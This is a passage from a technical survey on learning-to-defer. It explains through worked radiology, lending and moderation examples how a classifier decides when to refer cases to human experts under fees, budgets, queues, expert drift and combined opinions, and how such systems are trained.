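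Bernstein and colleagues also consider that radiologists with fewer films to read might catch cancers they would otherwise have missed. If they caught 30% of those, the net loss would be 121 cancers at the higher threshold and none at the lower one. The 30% is illustrative, and the true figure is unknown.

Health economists set the exchange rate explicitly by pricing a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* models the UK breast screening programme at £20,000 per QALY. Replacing both readers with AI was the best option, saving £160 and gaining 0.00009 QALYs per woman. Keeping one reader alongside the AI saved £31 and gained 0.00019 QALYs. Adding AI to two readers gained the most health, 0.00023 QALYs, but cost an extra £73.

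At £20,000 per QALY, even the largest of these health gains is worth less than £5 per woman, so cost differences determine the ranking. Keeping one reader would beat using AI alone only if a QALY were worth more than about £1 million. The ranking is therefore insensitive to the value placed on a QALY, but it could change if the estimates of costs or accuracy are wrong.

In the Singapore study, by contrast, AI-assisted reading had the best economic profile. AI alone missed the fewest cancers, 85 against 144 for conventional double reading, but it raised 4,097 false alarms and increased total costs.

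Fees can matter as much as the cost of errors. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, paying an outside company €4.80 per examination to read the mammograms made AI-assisted screening €31,752 more expensive than conventional screening. With the cost of treating cancer included, AI-assisted screening saved €28,120 despite the fee. The choice therefore depended on whether the screening budget also had to cover treatment.

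## Limited referrals and experts who change

The top-1 rule can send an expert more cases than the expert has time for. Suppose five films arrive and the radiologist can read only two of them. The saving from deferring a film is the expected cost of its cheapest label minus the expected cost $D(x)$ of its cheapest expert:

$$\Delta(x) = \min_{y \leq n} C_y(x) - D(x).$$

| Film | Saving | Saving after an extra fee of 0.15 | No limit | Room for two |
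|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Defer | Defer |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Defer | Defer |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.05 | Defer | Answer |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.10 | Defer | Answer |
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.25 | Answer | Answer |

Without a limit, the top-1 rule defers the first four films, which saves 0.80 compared with answering all five. If only two films can be deferred, it is best to defer the two with the largest savings, which together save 0.65.

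With an extra fee of 0.15 per referral, the top-1 rule would refer the same two films, as it would with any other extra fee between 0.10 and 0.25. The fee is hypothetical and represents the value of a place in the radiologist's day. A third place would reduce the loss by another 0.10, and removing the second would increase it by 0.25.

### The threshold for a budget

Now suppose experts can see at most a share $b$ of all inputs. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the system defers input $x$. Compared with always answering, the system saves $\mathbb{E}[s(X)\Delta(X)]$ on average, and the budget requires $\mathbb{E}[s(X)] \leq b$. For any extra fee $\tau \geq 0$,

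$$\mathbb{E}[s\Delta] = \mathbb{E}[s(\Delta - \tau)] + \tau\,\mathbb{E}[s] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}[\max\{\Delta - \tau, 0\}] + \tau b.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $s$, so it is a ceiling on what any policy within the budget can save. A policy reaches this ceiling if it defers wherever $\Delta(x) > \tau$, answers wherever $\Delta(x) < \tau$, and uses the whole budget. For the five films, $b = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0.15$ give a ceiling of $0.07 + 0.06 = 0.13$ per film, or 0.65 in total.

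Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) state the result as a theorem in *To Ask or Not to Ask*. The system should defer when $\Delta(x) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest non-negative number such that at most a share $b$ of inputs have a larger saving. With a budget of 20%, the fifth of inputs with the largest savings go to the expert. If fewer than a fifth have a positive saving, $\tau$ is zero and the ordinary top-1 rule applies. The theorem assumes that savings vary continuously, so that no sizeable group of inputs has exactly the same saving.

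If each expert has a separate limit, as in the work of Alves and colleagues, each also has a separate implied fee. This can change which expert gets a case. In the earlier five-entity example, expert A had an expected cost of 0.30 and expert B 0.35. If A's limited time adds an implied fee of 0.08 and B has time to spare, A's total is 0.38 and the case should go to B.

In practice, a system has to decide on each case as it comes, so it needs the threshold in advance. Many experiments instead run the model on a whole test set, sort the results and defer the top share, which Zhang and colleagues criticize for this reason. Pugnana and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the threshold on separate data. Zhang and colleagues build the target coverage into training. When they trained their method for 20% and for 60% coverage and then moved the threshold, the two versions gave quite different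 accuracy curves, so a model trained for one budget may do poorly at another.

### When the best policy has to choose at random

Suppose the five films represent five equally common kinds, and the radiologist has time for 30% of all films. The theorem's threshold is then 0.25. Deferring only films with larger savings would send the radiologist 20% of films. As with a required coverage, the best policy fills the remaining time at random, deferring films of the second kind with probability

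$$p = \frac{b - P(\Delta > \tau)}{P(\Delta = \tau)} = \frac{0.3 - 0.2}{0.2} = 0.5.$$

Charusaie and Samadi (2024) derive the general form of this policy in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*. With a single budget, the system has to randomise only if a group of inputs ties at the threshold and the budget runs out partway through that group.

The problem is much harder if the policy cannot randomise. Suppose the radiologist can read half of all films. Kind 1 makes up 30% of films, and deferring one saves 0.40. Kinds 2 and 3 make up 25% each, and deferring one saves 0.36. Deferring any other film saves nothing. If the system defers all of kind 1, it has too little capacity left for all of kind 2 or all of kind 3, and the average saving is 0.12. Deferring kinds 2 and 3 instead uses the full capacity and saves 0.18, so the best policy without randomisation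 skips the films with the largest saving. A policy that can randomise defers all of kind 1 and uses the remaining 20% for films of kinds 2 and 3, for an average saving of $0.12 + 0.072 = 0.192$.

Packing groups of different sizes into a fixed budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best non-random policy under a referral budget is also NP-hard.

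Their main theorem allows several constraints at once, such as a referral budget and a limit on the difference between two groups. Each constraint has one multiplier. For each constraint, the system multiplies an option's contribution to that constraint by the multiplier and subtracts the result from the option's score. It then picks the option with the highest score. The result applies when the policy meets each limit exactly and the limits leave some room for adjustment.

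A budget adds the same penalty to every referral, but a fairness constraint can add a different one for each input. Suppose a lender must approve two equally large groups at similar rates, and group A currently gets more approvals. The multiplier might give a penalty of 0.10 for each approval in group A and a bonus of 0.10 for each in group B. Suppose also that approval is the right decision for an applicant with probability 0.52, and that the expert is right 55% of the time on such applicants and approves 80% of them.

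| Option | No constraint | Applicant in group A | Applicant in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Refuse | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Defer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The system would refuse the applicant in group A and defer the one in group B to the expert. Applying this rule requires data on how often the expert approves such applicants, as well as how often the expert is right.

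Charusaie and Samadi tested the method on records of 7,214 criminal defendants, with human predictions of reoffending for 1,000 of them. It produced smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants than two earlier methods, but was not necessarily more accurate when the size of the gap didn't matter.

### Queues for expert review

A threshold meets a budget only on average. If it defers 20% of films on average and 100 unrelated films arrive each day, the radiologist will get more than 24 on about 13% of days. Some films then have to wait, and the budget theorem doesn't account for this delay.

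In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) study a platform that keeps or removes each post immediately and can also send it to human reviewers, who correct any mistake. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Posts come in $K$ types. Without review, a post of type $k$ causes an average loss of $r_k$ per period for a lifetime of $\ell_k$ periods. Their rule, BACID, sends the post for review if

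$$r_k \ell_k \;\geq\; Q_k \sqrt{K \ell_{\max}},$$

where $Q_k$ is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest lifetime. The right-hand side acts as an implied fee that rises with the queue.

Suppose there is one type of post, with a loss of 1 per period and a lifetime of 100 periods. One post arrives each period, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review in any period.

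- With no reviews, the platform loses 100 per period.
- If every post goes to review, the queue grows by about half a post per period, and posts eventually expire before anyone reads them. Over a long run, the loss is at least 67 per period.
- BACID sends a post for review only when at most 10 are waiting. Half of the posts get a review, and the loss is 50 from the others plus 11 from posts in the queue, or 61 in total.
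- With the same reviewing capacity and no waiting, the loss would be 50.

In this steady example, a shorter queue would be better. Sending a post only when no other is waiting would cost 51 per period. A longer queue is more useful when arrivals and staffing fluctuate, because reviewers can work through it in quiet periods.

For a fixed number of types, BACID's extra loss over an ideal plan with the same capacity grows no faster than the square root of the longest post lifetime, even if arrivals and staffing vary. A fixed threshold's extra loss can grow in proportion to that lifetime. Lykouris and Weng prove that no deterministic policy of a standard kind can improve on the square-root rate.

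The platform may also have to learn the losses from reviews, which it gets only for the posts it sends to reviewers. In one of their examples, the queue of text posts is always longer than the queue of videos, so reviewers almost certainly never reach a video. The platform then keeps every video, although 95% are harmful. Their remedy prioritizes one post at a time from a type that the system can't yet classify reliably.

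In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to a language model whose uncertain answers go into a queue for experts. Each deferral has a fee, and each waiting question adds a holding cost every round. The optimal rule defers when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which is the fee plus the expected increase in future costs from lengthening the queue. This marginal cost depends on the time left and the number of questions waiting.

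The calculation is easiest in the last round, when the only future cost is clearing the queue. Suppose the fee is 0.05, the holding cost is 0.01, a mistake costs 1, and the experts finish one question per round with probability 0.5. With $q$ questions already waiting, the marginal cost works out to

$$0.05 + 0.01 \times \frac{q + 1 - 0.5}{0.5} = 0.06 + 0.02\,q.$$

The system should defer an answer with a 20% chance of error if no questions are waiting, but not if ten are, because the marginal cost of deferring is then 0.26. In earlier rounds, the calculation must also include the effect on later deferrals.

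The model's accuracy at each level of confidence is unknown at first, and the system receives the correct answer only for questions it defers. An overestimate of that accuracy could therefore persist, because the system would stop deferring the questions that could correct it. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate, which makes the system defer more while evidence is scarce.

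With $K$ levels of confidence and $T$ rounds, the total extra loss from learning grows at most like $\sqrt{KT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average extra loss per round therefore falls about tenfold with a hundred times as many rounds. If every level is clearly on one side of the threshold, the total grows only like $K \log T$. In a test on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts cleared each question before the next round, but was essential when they were slower. Both queue models assume the experts are always right.

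### Experts who come and go

If some experts are off duty, the system chooses the option with the lowest expected cost among the labels and the available experts. In the five-entity example, the system defers to B at an expected cost of 0.35 if only A is away, and answers with label 1 at an expected cost of 0.45 if both A and B are away.

A score-based model now has to rank more of the options correctly. Scores of 5, 4, 3, 6 and 0 led to the optimal choice when A was present, but without A they lead the system to answer with label 1 instead of asking B, which raises the expected loss by 0.10.

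*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns while the set of experts changes from round to round. After the system predicts a label or defers to an expert, it finds out only whether that choice was right, so it sometimes has to pick an available option at random to learn about the others.

Under several technical assumptions, its total extra loss over $T$ rounds, compared with the best fixed linear scoring model in hindsight, grows at most like $T^{2/3}$. Cutting the average extra loss per round tenfold could then take a thousand times as many rounds. Under a further condition on the scores, the total grows at most like $\sqrt{T}$, and a hundred times as many rounds would be enough.

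### Experts whose accuracy drifts

Even an expert who is always available may not be equally accurate all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The optimal rule uses the expert's accuracy at the time of the decision. If the radiologist's accuracy on our first chest film fell from 0.85 to 0.65 during a shift, the system should stop deferring such films.

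The difficulty is estimating the expert's current accuracy. The paper compares two methods. One learns a separate deferral score for each position in the sequence. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries forward information from earlier cases, including whether the expert was right on recent referrals. Both extend Mozannar and Sontag's training loss, and the evidence for them is experimental.

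The main test used CIFAR-10 photographs and simulated experts whose accuracy was based on the records of three real annotators. A second test used the annotators' actual answers.

| Annotator | Ordinary deferral | Recurrent network | Gain with simulated answers | Gain with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
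| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |

With only 200 real answers per annotator, the last gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of drift. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points in the simulation, although feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

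On chest X-rays, the recurrent network raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836. AUROC is the probability that a case with a finding gets a higher score than a case without it. The simulated radiologist followed real fatigue curves, but the researchers amplified the drift to make differences between methods easier to see, so the gain with a real radiologist could be smaller.

These experiments treat drift as independent of the system's choices, but fatigue can also come from the referrals themselves. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* describes a model by Zhang and others in which accuracy depends on cumulative workload. If each referral lowers the expert's accuracy by 0.002 on each of the next 20 referrals, it causes 0.04 additional expected errors, so the system should add 0.04 to the fee. But a system that defers too rarely can't detect when a tired expert has recovered.

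### People who know that the model has deferred

Most tests of deferral use answers that people gave without AI. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether people answer differently when they know that a model has deferred. They asked 198 online participants whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred all 80 photographs, which were chosen so that its own answer was right on half of them. The participants didn't know this, and the message beside each photograph varied at random.

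With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time. When they were told only that the model had deferred, accuracy rose to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who saw this message thought the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. Averaged over the conditions with and without the deferral message, showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. People were more likely to follow the model when they were unsure, and the photographs they found difficult were often the ones the model got wrong. The researchers don't expect the same pattern in every task or at every level of expertise.

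Clinicians reacted differently in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 259 clinicians treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI gave a separate prediction for each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the system replaced all the wrong predictions and a few right ones with a message that the model was deferring. The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold a prediction.

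| Condition | Treatment accuracy | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The second column of percentages is the share of needed treatments that clinicians left out, and the third is the share of unneeded treatments they gave. Deferral prevented the increase in unnecessary treatments but not the increase in missed ones. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was.

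Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have thought the message meant the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Clinicians may also have focused on the conditions for which they could see a prediction. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference.

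The two studies have opposite results, but both show that an expert's accuracy can depend on how the system presents a referral. The expected loss from deferring should therefore be based on experts' accuracy when they receive deferred cases. Suppose a clinician is right 62% of the time when working alone and 55% after a deferral message, while the model's best label has a posterior of 0.58. Records of the clinician working alone would favour deferring, but the system should answer. To find the 55% figure, a hospital would have to record what clinicians decide while using the deferral system.

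## Choosing one answer or combining several

The top-1 rule is optimal only among rules that use a single answer unchanged. Pugnana and colleagues give an example in which this restriction halves the accuracy. Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 0 or 1, and each of the four combinations has its own class. The model receives only $x_1$, perhaps a summary of vital signs. The expert receives only $x_2$, perhaps something the patient says about past illnesses.

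| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | Class 1 | Class 2 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | Class 3 | Class 4 |

All four classes are equally common. If $x_1 = 0$, the model can only narrow the class to 1 or 2. If $x_2 = 0$, the expert can only narrow it to 1 or 3. Each is right half the time, and $x_1$ does not predict whether the expert will be right, so no deferral rule can exceed an accuracy of 1/2. A predictor that receives both features is always right.

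The limit of 1/2 holds if the expert picks at random between the two classes that fit, but it can be higher if the expert guesses differently. An expert who always answers 1 when $x_2 = 0$ and 2 when $x_2 = 1$ is also right half the time, but is always right when $x_1 = 0$ and never when $x_1 = 1$. The system could then reach 75% accuracy by deferring whenever $x_1 = 0$ and guessing otherwise.

The expert's answer can reveal $x_2$ even if the expert doesn't report it. Suppose $x_1 = 0$ and the expert who guesses at random answers 3. The answer is wrong, because class 3 requires $x_1 = 1$. Since this expert answers 3 only when $x_2 = 0$, the class must be 1. The wrong answer is as informative as the right one would have been, but a system that defers to the expert still outputs 3.

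### Learning to ask

Pugnana and colleagues call their alternative learning to ask. When the system asks, a second predictor $g$ takes the input together with the expert's feedback $u$ and gives the final answer. The feedback can be a label, a measurement or a whole report. Deferral is the special case in which $g$ repeats the expert's label. If asking costs a fee $\beta$ and $f$ is the ordinary predictor, the system should ask when

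$$P(g(x, u) \neq Y \mid x) + \beta \;<\; P(f(x) \neq Y \mid x).$$

This is the top-1 rule with "ask and combine" as one of the entities. If there is a limit on questions instead of a fee, the budget threshold replaces $\beta$.

In *Defer-and-Fusion*, Charusaie, Jafari Fesharaki and Samadi (2024) had already derived an optimal predictor that can request a human decision and combine it with its own. They report that it strictly improves on deferral, both in theory and in experiments.

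The improvement can't be strict in every problem. Suppose there are two labels and the only feedback is one expert's label. For a given $x$, the second predictor has only four options: always answer 1, always answer 2, repeat the expert's label or reverse it. The first two are the same as predicting without the expert, and the third is the same as deferring. Reversal is the only new option, and it can help only if the expert is wrong more than half the time on such inputs. With four labels, there are $4^4 = 256$ ways to turn the expert's answer into a final one, and some can be much better than repeating it.

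This may explain a result from Pugnana and colleagues, who used about 4,400 chest X-rays with two possible labels, healthy or not healthy. When the expert supplied only a label, learning to ask did no better than deferral. In another test, the second predictor received the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions, and accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with deferral, at a coverage of 10%. Some of that gain may come from consulting more people, because the shares came from at least three physicians per image, while the deferral system got one simulated label.

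### Two experts and a vote

With a second expert, combining answers can help even when there are only two possible labels. Suppose the model's best label has a posterior of 0.70, and each expert is right with probability 0.75, whichever label is true. Suppose also that the experts' errors are independent given the true label. Without fees, the top-1 rule defers to either expert and is right 75% of the time.

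Now let the model's label and the two experts vote. The majority is right if both experts are right, or if they disagree and the model is right:

$$0.75^2 + 0.70 \times (2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25) = 0.5625 + 0.2625 = 0.825.$$

No other way of combining the model and the two experts does better. The model gives odds of 7 to 3 in favour of its label, and each expert's answer multiplies the odds of the label it names by 3. If the experts agree, their label is the more probable one, because their joint factor of 9 is larger than the model's odds. If they disagree, their factors cancel and the model's label remains the more probable.

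With only one expert, combining answers would do no better than deferral here, as the argument about two labels implies, so the whole gain of 0.075 comes from adding the second expert. If the rule could choose only a single entity, that second expert would be redundant.

Fees make the difference clearer. If each expert charges 0.06, the expected costs are as follows.

| Experts asked | Chance of error | Fees | Expected cost |
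|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.175 | 0.12 | 0.295 |

Neither expert is worth asking alone, but the pair is. A system that compares experts one at a time would never ask them.

Asking one expert first lowers the expected cost further, to $0.175 + 0.084 = 0.259$. If that expert agrees with the model, the second can't change the result, so the system asks the second only when the first expert and the model disagree. They disagree 40% of the time, so the system asks for 1.4 expert answers on average. Asking in sequence works only if there is time to wait for the first answer.

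Whether the experts make the same mistakes matters for a vote but not for deferral. If they always give the same answer, the best combination is right 75% of the time. If they are never both wrong, the best combination is right whenever they agree and 70% of the time when they disagree, which makes it right 85% of the time overall.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The odds calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, analyse a version for one expert that Gavin Kerrigan and others had proposed. After the expert answers $m$, the probability of label $y$ becomes

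$$P(Y = y \mid x, m) = \frac{\eta_y(x)\, P(M = m \mid Y = y)}{\sum_{y'} \eta_{y'}(x)\, P(M = m \mid Y = y')}.$$

*PLACO* (2026) uses a version of this formula extended to several people, arguing that deferral is not enough when experts are expensive and make mistakes.

The formula assumes that, once the true label is known, the model's output says nothing more about how the expert will answer. This fails if both rely on the same evidence. Suppose a second model reads our chest film, and over all films it is right 85% of the time, with or without pneumonia. It also answers "no pneumonia". The formula then raises the probability of that label from 0.70 to

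$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.85}{0.70 \times 0.85 + 0.30 \times 0.15} = 0.93.$$

But the second model's answer depends only on the film, and the posterior of 0.70 already takes the whole film into account, so the true probability is still 0.70.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this kind of overconfidence arises even when the model's posterior is exactly right. They tested the formula on 28,997 human classifications of photographs, while varying how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. The model whose confidence best matched its accuracy never gave the best combination. It did on images of skin lesions, where they simulated a human who saw only the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion, presumably because the human's evidence was separate from the model's.

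### Taking the $k$ cheapest entities

Montreuil and colleagues let the system consult $k$ entities on each input. In *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer*, the loss for a set of entities $S$ is the sum of their costs, so its expected value is

$$\sum_{j \in S} C_j(x).$$

The optimal set therefore contains the $k$ entities with the lowest expected costs. If a set left out one of these and included an entity with a higher expected cost, swapping the two would lower the sum.

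Since no cost is negative, adding an entity can never lower this loss. Any benefit must come from combining the answers, which the loss doesn't measure. In the voting example, suppose each expert now charges 0.04 and the system breaks tied votes at random.

| $k$ | Entities consulted | Sum of expected costs | Accuracy of the vote | Error plus fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One expert | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
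| 2 | Both experts | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Both experts and the best label | 0.88 | 0.825 | 0.255 |
| 4 | Both experts and both labels | 1.58 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The sum is lowest for $k = 1$, but the vote's error plus fees is lowest for $k = 3$. Adding a fourth entity removes the gain because the two labels cancel each other in the vote.

Even for a fixed $k$, the entities with the lowest expected losses aren't always the best group. Suppose the system can also consult an exact copy of the first expert. With $k = 3$, the rule picks the first expert, the copy and the second expert, because each has an expected loss of 0.29, compared with 0.30 for the best label. The first expert and the copy then win every vote, and accuracy falls back to 0.75. Copies don't affect the top-1 rule, but here they take up places that could go to independent opinions.

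A different loss would penalize the system only when none of the consulted entities gives the right label. In their later paper, *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, Montreuil and colleagues reject this loss because it ignores the fees and reliability of the experts consulted, and can't be split into one term per entity. It would also reward useless sets, such as the set of all $n$ labels, which always includes the right label but doesn't identify it.

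### A variable number of entities

Some inputs need more opinions than others, so the 2025 paper also trains a second network to choose $k$ for each input. This network's loss is the error of the combined answer, which the summed loss does not measure, plus a multiple of the fees. However, the system still has to take entities in the order of the first network's scores.

On CIFAR-10, a majority vote with a variable $k$ was right on 95.53% of images, with average fees of 0.192 per image. The best fixed $k$ reached 94.7% with fees of 0.199. Montreuil and colleagues attribute the gain to asking few entities about easy images and more about hard ones.

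Each of the six simulated experts was right 94% of the time on five of the ten classes and guessed at random on the rest, for an overall accuracy of about 52%. Their fees ranged from 0.03 to 0.05, so even the variable version consulted about five experts per image. That is a lot for a task with so many easy images, and it would be hard to justify with human experts.

The comparison also isn't quite like for like, because the network that chose $k$ used CLIP, a large pretrained image model, while the network that ranked the entities was small and trained from scratch. Changing $k$ can change which label wins the vote, so the stronger network may have improved the answers as well as saving fees. The paper reports the same pattern on photographs of house numbers, again without human experts.

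The later paper gives as a motivation tumour boards, meetings where radiologists, pathologists, oncologists and surgeons review a patient's case together. A vote captures only part of this process, because board members can also explain their reasons and change their minds.

### Giving an expert more information

In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil and colleagues keep the single answer but let the system buy information for the expert who gives it, as in the earlier example of a bank choosing a fraud model and a report. Let $C_{j,k}(x)$ be the expected cost of expert $j$ with source $k$, including both fees, where $k = 0$ means no extra information. The optimal policy finds the best source for each expert and then compares the experts:

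$$\min_j \; \min_k \; C_{j,k}(x).$$

A source is worth buying for an expert only if it reduces that expert's expected loss by more than its fee. In the earlier five-entity example, expert A had an expected cost of 0.30 and expert B had 0.35. Suppose a report costs 0.02 and would cut B's chance of error from 0.10 to 0.01, but A's only from 0.20 to 0.19. Buying the report would lower B's expected cost to 0.28, making B with the report the best choice, but would raise A's to 0.31.

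The main difficulty is in training. A natural surrogate loss multiplies a term for the choice of expert by a term for the choice of source. Montreuil and colleagues prove that training with this product can lead to the wrong expert even with unlimited data. Suppose expert 1 has a cost of 0.10 without a report and 0.90 with it, and expert 2 has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is expert 1 without the report. With exponential losses, however, training effectively picks the expert with the lowest $2\sqrt{uv}$, where $u$ and $v$ are the costs without and with the report. This is 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2, so the trained system picks expert 2 because of expert 1's high cost with the report, even though the best choice doesn't use the report.

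Their own method picks one expert as a reference and estimates how often each pair of expert and source errs when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If a pair errs in 10% of cases where the reference is right and 60% of cases where it is wrong, and the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the pair's chance of error is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.20$. Adding the fees gives the pair's expected cost.

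The researchers tested the method on checking factual claims and detecting fraud. When the training data included every source for every case, it had the lowest average cost at every fee they tried, but the margins were small. At one fee, its average cost on factual claims was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a standard loss over all pairs. At another, its average cost on fraud was 0.253, compared with 0.258. The researchers measured these costs on development data that they also used to choose some of the method's settings, so the margins could differ on new data.

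### Correcting an expert's answer

An expert can be inaccurate in a predictable way. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high a temperature. Under ordinary deferral, its forecast may be too inaccurate to justify the fee. If the system could subtract the usual excess, the same forecast might be well worth the fee.

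Their system predicts numbers and measures loss by squared error. It chooses an expert and a correction function before it buys the answer, and then applies the function to whatever answer arrives. Let $L(x)$ be the expected loss of the system's own prediction, and let $W_j(x)$ be the lowest expected loss that any allowed correction of expert $j$'s answer can achieve. The optimal cost is

$$\min\Big\{L(x),\; \min_j\,[\,W_j(x) + \beta_j\,]\Big\}.$$

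A simplified version of an example in the paper shows how correcting an expert's answer can change whether the system should ask for it. The outcome is 0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, and the system predicts 0, for an expected squared loss of 0.09. An expert always reports the outcome plus 0.2 and charges a fee of 0.06. If the system uses the expert's answer unchanged, the loss plus the fee is $0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10$, so it shouldn't ask. If it subtracts 0.2 from the answer first, the loss is zero and the total is 0.06, so it should ask because this is less than 0.09.

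In practice the system has to learn the correction from the expert answers it requests. A poor early correction can make a useful expert seem not worth consulting, and if the system then stops asking, the correction never improves. The algorithm allows for this by bounding how much of the observed loss could come from a poorly learned correction. If the best corrections and their expected losses follow linear models, the algorithm's total extra loss over $T$ rounds grows at most like $\sqrt{T}\log T$, so the average per round tends to zero.

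The researchers compared the method with seven others that use answers unchanged, on one synthetic dataset and three series of weather data. Its cost was the lowest on all four, about 2% to 7% below that of the best alternative. On two of the weather series it asked an expert in every scored round, so its advantage there can't have come from choosing when to ask. Most of the benefit seems to come from the corrections, because a more standard method for choosing experts did equally well on three of the four datasets when it used the same corrections. All the experts were trained models or simulated sensors, whereas a human forecaster who learned of the corrections might start to adjust for them.

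### Reasons to keep a single answer

Each of these designs can still use the lowest-expected-cost rule if the list contains the right combinations, but that list can be very long. With ten experts, the top-1 rule needs ten expert accuracies at each input. Those experts can form 1,023 groups, and each group's accuracy depends on how its members' mistakes coincide. Few hospitals would have enough cases read by the same several radiologists to estimate this well.

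Some ways of combining answers need less data than deferral, which has to estimate the expert's accuracy at each input. The formula for one expert needs only a table of how often the expert gives each answer for each true label, and the cases in that table don't have to be ones the model trained on. But the formula needs less data because it assumes independence, and the chest film example showed that this assumption can fail badly.

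Deferral also preserves the calibration of whoever answers, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the labels are right. By contrast, Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, the combinations they study lose some of what the human knows about how likely each label is. A single label doesn't show how sure the human was, and a table of error rates averages over easy and hard cases.

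The rejector, however, has to choose without the information that only the human has. A system that combines answers gets some of that information through the human's answer.

Charusaie and colleagues credit deferral with saving experts' time, although a system that combines answers can also save time if it asks experts only when necessary. Deferral also makes it clearer who is responsible. A radiologist who reads a deferred film is responsible for the diagnosis. If a formula replaces the radiologist's answer, or two experts outvote a third, the final answer may be more accurate, but it is less clear who should explain it to the patient.

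## Training a network to follow the rule with one expert

The optimal rule for one expert compares the largest posterior with the expert's accuracy at $x$, but a hospital knows neither number. It has past cases, each with an input $x$, the correct label $y$ and the expert's answer $m$. Usually no two inputs are the same, so the hospital can't estimate the expert's accuracy at one input by counting correct answers. The network has to learn which number is larger from cases that each give only one label and one expert answer for an input.

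Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of mistakes the system makes on the past cases. Suppose a score-based model gives our chest film scores of 0.4 for pneumonia, 1.1 for no pneumonia and 1.6 for the radiologist. Raising the second score to 1.2 still leaves the radiologist's score highest, so the number of mistakes stays the same and the gradient is zero. The number can change only when the top two scores cross, and then it jumps. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, which varies smoothly with the scores.

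### One extra output

An ordinary classifier has one score per label, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Mozannar and Sontag add one more output for deferral, written $\perp$. If $g_j(x)$ is the score of option $j$, its share is

$$p_j(x) = \frac{e^{g_j(x)}}{\sum_k e^{g_k(x)}}.$$

For the film, the shares are 0.16, 0.32 and 0.52. The loss on one past case is

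$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log p_\perp(x).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers, which falls as the share of the correct label rises. The second term applies only if the expert was right, and it falls as the deferral share rises. If the expert was wrong, a larger deferral share only reduces the share available to the correct label.

Suppose the film shows no pneumonia and the radiologist said so. A step of gradient descent changes the scores for "no pneumonia" and deferral in proportion to 1 minus twice their shares, which gives 0.36 and −0.05 respectively. The deferral score falls slightly, even though the radiologist was right, because the loss on this case is lowest when the correct label and deferral each have a share of one half. This even split causes problems later with simple models.

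The loss is a special case of a more general loss for cost-sensitive learning, which weights each option's logarithm by the highest cost among the options minus that option's own cost. If a mistake has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the weight is 1 for the correct label and for deferring to an expert who is right, and 0 for every other option.

### Why the highest share follows the rule

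Write $a$ for the expert's accuracy at $x$. Averaging the loss over the labels and expert answers that can occur at this input gives

$$-\sum_y \eta_y(x) \log p_y(x) - a \log p_\perp(x).$$

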